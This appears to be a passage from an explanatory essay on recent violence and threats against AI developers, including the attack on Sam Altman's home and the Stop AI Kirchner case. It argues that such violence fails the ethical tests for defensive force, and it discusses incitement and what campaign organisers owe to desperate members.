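His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he was having an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). But Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said there was no evidence of mental illness, Courthouse News reports. At a hearing in July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence wasn't pursuing this for the time being. No court has found him guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing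 Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) adds that the judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. Police had also been looking into whether someone helped him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026), but they had named no accomplice.

His known links to the campaign groups are slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and says that he posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years. None openly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events. He also joined Stop AI's online forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after a firm "yes", according to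 the group's account in Goldman (2026), *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Stop AI also condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The groups have an obvious interest in playing down any connection, but nothing public contradicts their accounts.

The danger may not come only from people who fear extinction. A few days earlier, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. Gibson said a note under the doormat read "No data centers". Police gave no suspect or motive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

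### The warning about a Stop AI co-founder

The earlier case involved Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the campaign group Stop AI. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a reported threat from him. Goldman reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people.

Stop AI said in a public statement that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence and had assaulted another member who refused him access to the group's money. It said the victim feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI company staff. The group said it told the police and expelled him, and also alerted the companies when members found his home unlocked and empty that Friday. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, which is hard to reconcile with what the callers reported. Kirchner never gave his side publicly, and there is no report that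 he attacked anyone at an AI company.

### When may people use force in defence?

Philosophers who accept defensive violence usually set conditions like these:

- **Liability:** the target has lost the right not to be harmed, normally by being responsible for an unjust threat.
- **Necessity:** no less harmful way of stopping the threat would do.
- **Proportionality:** the harm is not excessive for the good it can be expected to do.
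- **Imminence:** the threat is about to strike, or this is the last chance to stop it.
- **Prospect of success:** the force has a real chance of averting the threat.

An attack on an AI developer has to meet all of them. It fails several even on assumptions that favour the attacker.

If frontier AI is not going to kill anyone, an executive who builds it has not made himself liable to attack, even if the attacker sincerely fears that it will. Well-informed people disagree about the danger, so an attacker risks somebody else's life on the assumption that one side is right. Someone who is certain of the danger will answer that executives know the risk and take it anyway. That might make them partly responsible, but by the same reasoning so are engineers, investors, chip makers, the officials who permit the work and, to a small degree, paying customers. A theory that makes millions of people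 legitimate targets is mistaken somewhere. Fire also endangers relatives, neighbours and firefighters, who threaten nobody. Even Elser's bomb killed eight people and missed Hitler, who had left the hall early.

Violence against AI developers is even harder to justify by its prospect of success. Stopping a man with a knife ends his attack, but no single person is essential to AI development. When OpenAI's board fired Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, where they would have built much the same models. OpenAI's rivals, including those in China, would have carried on too. Burning down an empty office would endanger fewer people than attacking someone's home, but a rich company can replace an office. Some philosophers excuse a lone victim from the requirement that defensive force have a reasonable chance of success, but they have in mind someone fighting off an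 attacker, not someone who travels to a stranger's house.

Violence against AI development fails the tests of both necessity and imminence because opponents of AI still have other methods. Many philosophers care about imminence mainly because a distant threat leaves time for such methods. Opponents have helped to defeat a Senate plan, pass state laws and stop data centres. A person who thinks only a year remains may find this too slow, but violence would be necessary only if it worked faster, and nobody has explained how a firebombing would help bring about a treaty.

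Someone who fears extinction will find proportionality the easiest condition to meet. With eight billion people alive, an attack with a one in a million chance of preventing extinction would save an expected 8,000 lives, against perhaps one death. But as with the blockade, a small chance of backlash can cancel the gain. If the attack also had a one in 500,000 chance of causing extinction, by discrediting people who would otherwise have won a treaty, the expected loss would be 16,000 lives.

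Someone who shares Andreessen's view that slowing AI causes deaths could use the same calculation to justify attacking PauseAI's organisers. People who want protection from that person can't reasonably claim an exception for their own violence.

The conditions allow force in some imaginable cases. If a man were about to release a deadly virus that an AI system had designed, a bystander could justifiably tackle him, because the bystander could see the threat, identify who was causing it and stop it on the spot. Someone who attacks an executive at home can do none of these things.

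### What if someone is certain of the danger?

Even someone certain that unchecked AI development would cause human extinction has strong practical reasons to reject violence, because preventing extinction would take the cooperation of people whom violence drives away.

Violent campaigns have a worse record than peaceful ones. Violence could also lose campaigners a lot of public goodwill, since a majority of Americans already think AI is moving too fast. After Kirchner's disappearance, John Sherman, a podcast host who had interviewed him, begged him not to use violence to make the world safer from AI. "It would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement," Sherman wrote, as quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

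Violence would also alienate AI companies' employees, who can refuse work, sign letters and tell the public what is happening. WIRED reported that during the 2025 lockdown, OpenAI told staff to remove their badges when leaving the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Employees who are afraid of protesters are less likely to stop and talk to them. Companies that fear attacks also have a good excuse for secrecy, which makes dangerous work harder to detect.

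Above all, people who fear extinction need governments to agree to limits and enforce them. Inspectors would have to visit data centres, and countries would have to trust one another's reports for years. Attacking a Californian executive gives China's government no reason to sign such an agreement and makes the American government more likely to treat people who want one as a security problem. The US attorney in San Francisco said prosecutors would treat the April attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy.

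Critics point out that some campaigners support the use of force by governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. The proposal is frightening, and people can reasonably reject it because it might start a war. But governments would be enforcing a known rule that the data centre's owners could choose to obey, whereas a private attacker decides alone what is forbidden, who is guilty and how to punish them. The unilateralist's curse is at its worst with private attacks, because one person's mistaken judgement can lead to a killing that nobody can undo.

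### Do warnings of extinction incite violence?

After the April attack, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite". Jenkins also blamed incendiary rhetoric about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who had worried about this since 2024, makes the case most fully in Techdirt and in comments to Goldman. It runs roughly as follows:

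1. Campaigners tell people that AI will probably kill everyone, and soon.
2. If that is true, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems small.
3. Some listeners are young, anxious or looking for a purpose, and will go further than the speaker intended.
4. So campaigners share responsibility for the violence that follows, even if they never call for it.

Weiss-Blatt cites uncomfortable statements that Stop AI's two founders made in 2024. Kirchner said on Sherman's podcast that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will soon be dead. Guido Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head".

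Some people replied to Krishnan that AI executives give the same warnings. Altman's "lights out for all of us" is as bleak as most placards. This shows that critics who blame only the campaigners are inconsistent, but not that the warnings are harmless. PauseAI argues more convincingly that frightened people look for something to do, and that without peaceful groups they would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly told Goldman that organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but nobody can count the people the groups calmed down, and the two cases fit it poorly. Kirchner was at the centre of a group committed to nonviolence, and Moreno-Gama had found both groups' forums before the attack.

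Two cases can't establish how often warnings lead to violence, particularly when one defendant may have been psychotic. Violence also becomes more likely as a movement grows. If 20,000 people join and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding that violence is justified, the chance that at least one does so is about 86%. A single attack is therefore weak evidence about the other 19,999, but a growing movement should expect to include such a person.

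The critics' argument is weakest at its second step. High stakes justify a sacrifice only if it might help, and violence probably wouldn't. Campaigners can make that plain by explaining why violence fails as well as condemning it. The fourth step also equates causing something with being to blame for it. If a newspaper accurately reports that a factory is poisoning a river and a reader burns the factory down, the reader is to blame. And if the danger from AI is real, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than speaking out.

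### Urgent speech and incitement

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone may write in a newspaper that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. American law draws a similar line. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

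Reichstadter's remark would not meet that legal test, and neither would almost anything else AI campaigners have published. But organisers should hold themselves to a higher standard than the law does. Urgent speech describes a danger as gravely as the evidence allows and asks people to respond peacefully. It becomes incitement in the moral sense when the speaker suggests that particular people deserve to be hurt or that violence is the only option left. Publishing an executive's home address next to a warning of extinction can also be incitement in this sense, even without explicitly mentioning violence.

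By this standard, "AI may kill everyone, so ring your senator" is acceptable even if it frightens people, but Reichstadter's remark about bullets is not. Stop AI's claim that OpenAI was engaged in the "attempted murder of everyone" falls in between. It doesn't call for violence, but murder implies an intention to kill, and there is no evidence that OpenAI's staff have one. The accusation also gives a would-be attacker grounds to claim that the staff are liable to be harmed. Calling OpenAI "reckless" would be just as serious a complaint and easier to defend.

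### What organisers owe to desperate members

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups. Organisers still have duties, because they ask people to think about the end of the world and then see up close how those people cope.

Some of the organisers' duties are routine. For example, PauseAI US makes volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law, and turns away placards with images such as blood. Organisers should also be honest about uncertainty, because someone who hears that everyone will certainly be dead in two years may stop caring about consequences. They shouldn't give people who are already struggling the most dangerous or exhausting roles, such as those involving repeated arrests or long fasts.

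When a member seems likely to hurt someone, organisers should tell the police and the people at risk, even if it embarrasses the group. California's courts have required something similar of therapists since the *Tarasoff* case in 1976, in which a patient told his psychologist he intended to kill a woman and later did so. Campaigners have no such professional duty, but the moral reason is much the same. Stop AI did most of this, and even City Journal, a severe critic, gave it credit for alerting the police. The group could perhaps have warned the companies a few days sooner, although its members had met Kirchner after the assault and didn't think he was an immediate threat.

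Expelling someone from a group or banning them from a forum protects the group but can leave that person more isolated. When a stranger asks about discussing violence, "yes, it will get you banned" is the right answer, but a moderator could also ask privately why he wants to know and tell him where to find help. Volunteers can't counsel everyone who joins a public server, but very few people ask that question. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, told The Washington Post that preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

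Most people in despair about AI are not a danger to others, and organisers who treat them all as suspects will teach them to hide their despair. Stop AI feared that Kirchner might harm himself as well as other people. The group ended its public statement by telling him that it cared about him and asking him to let them know he was okay. He was still missing in April 2026.
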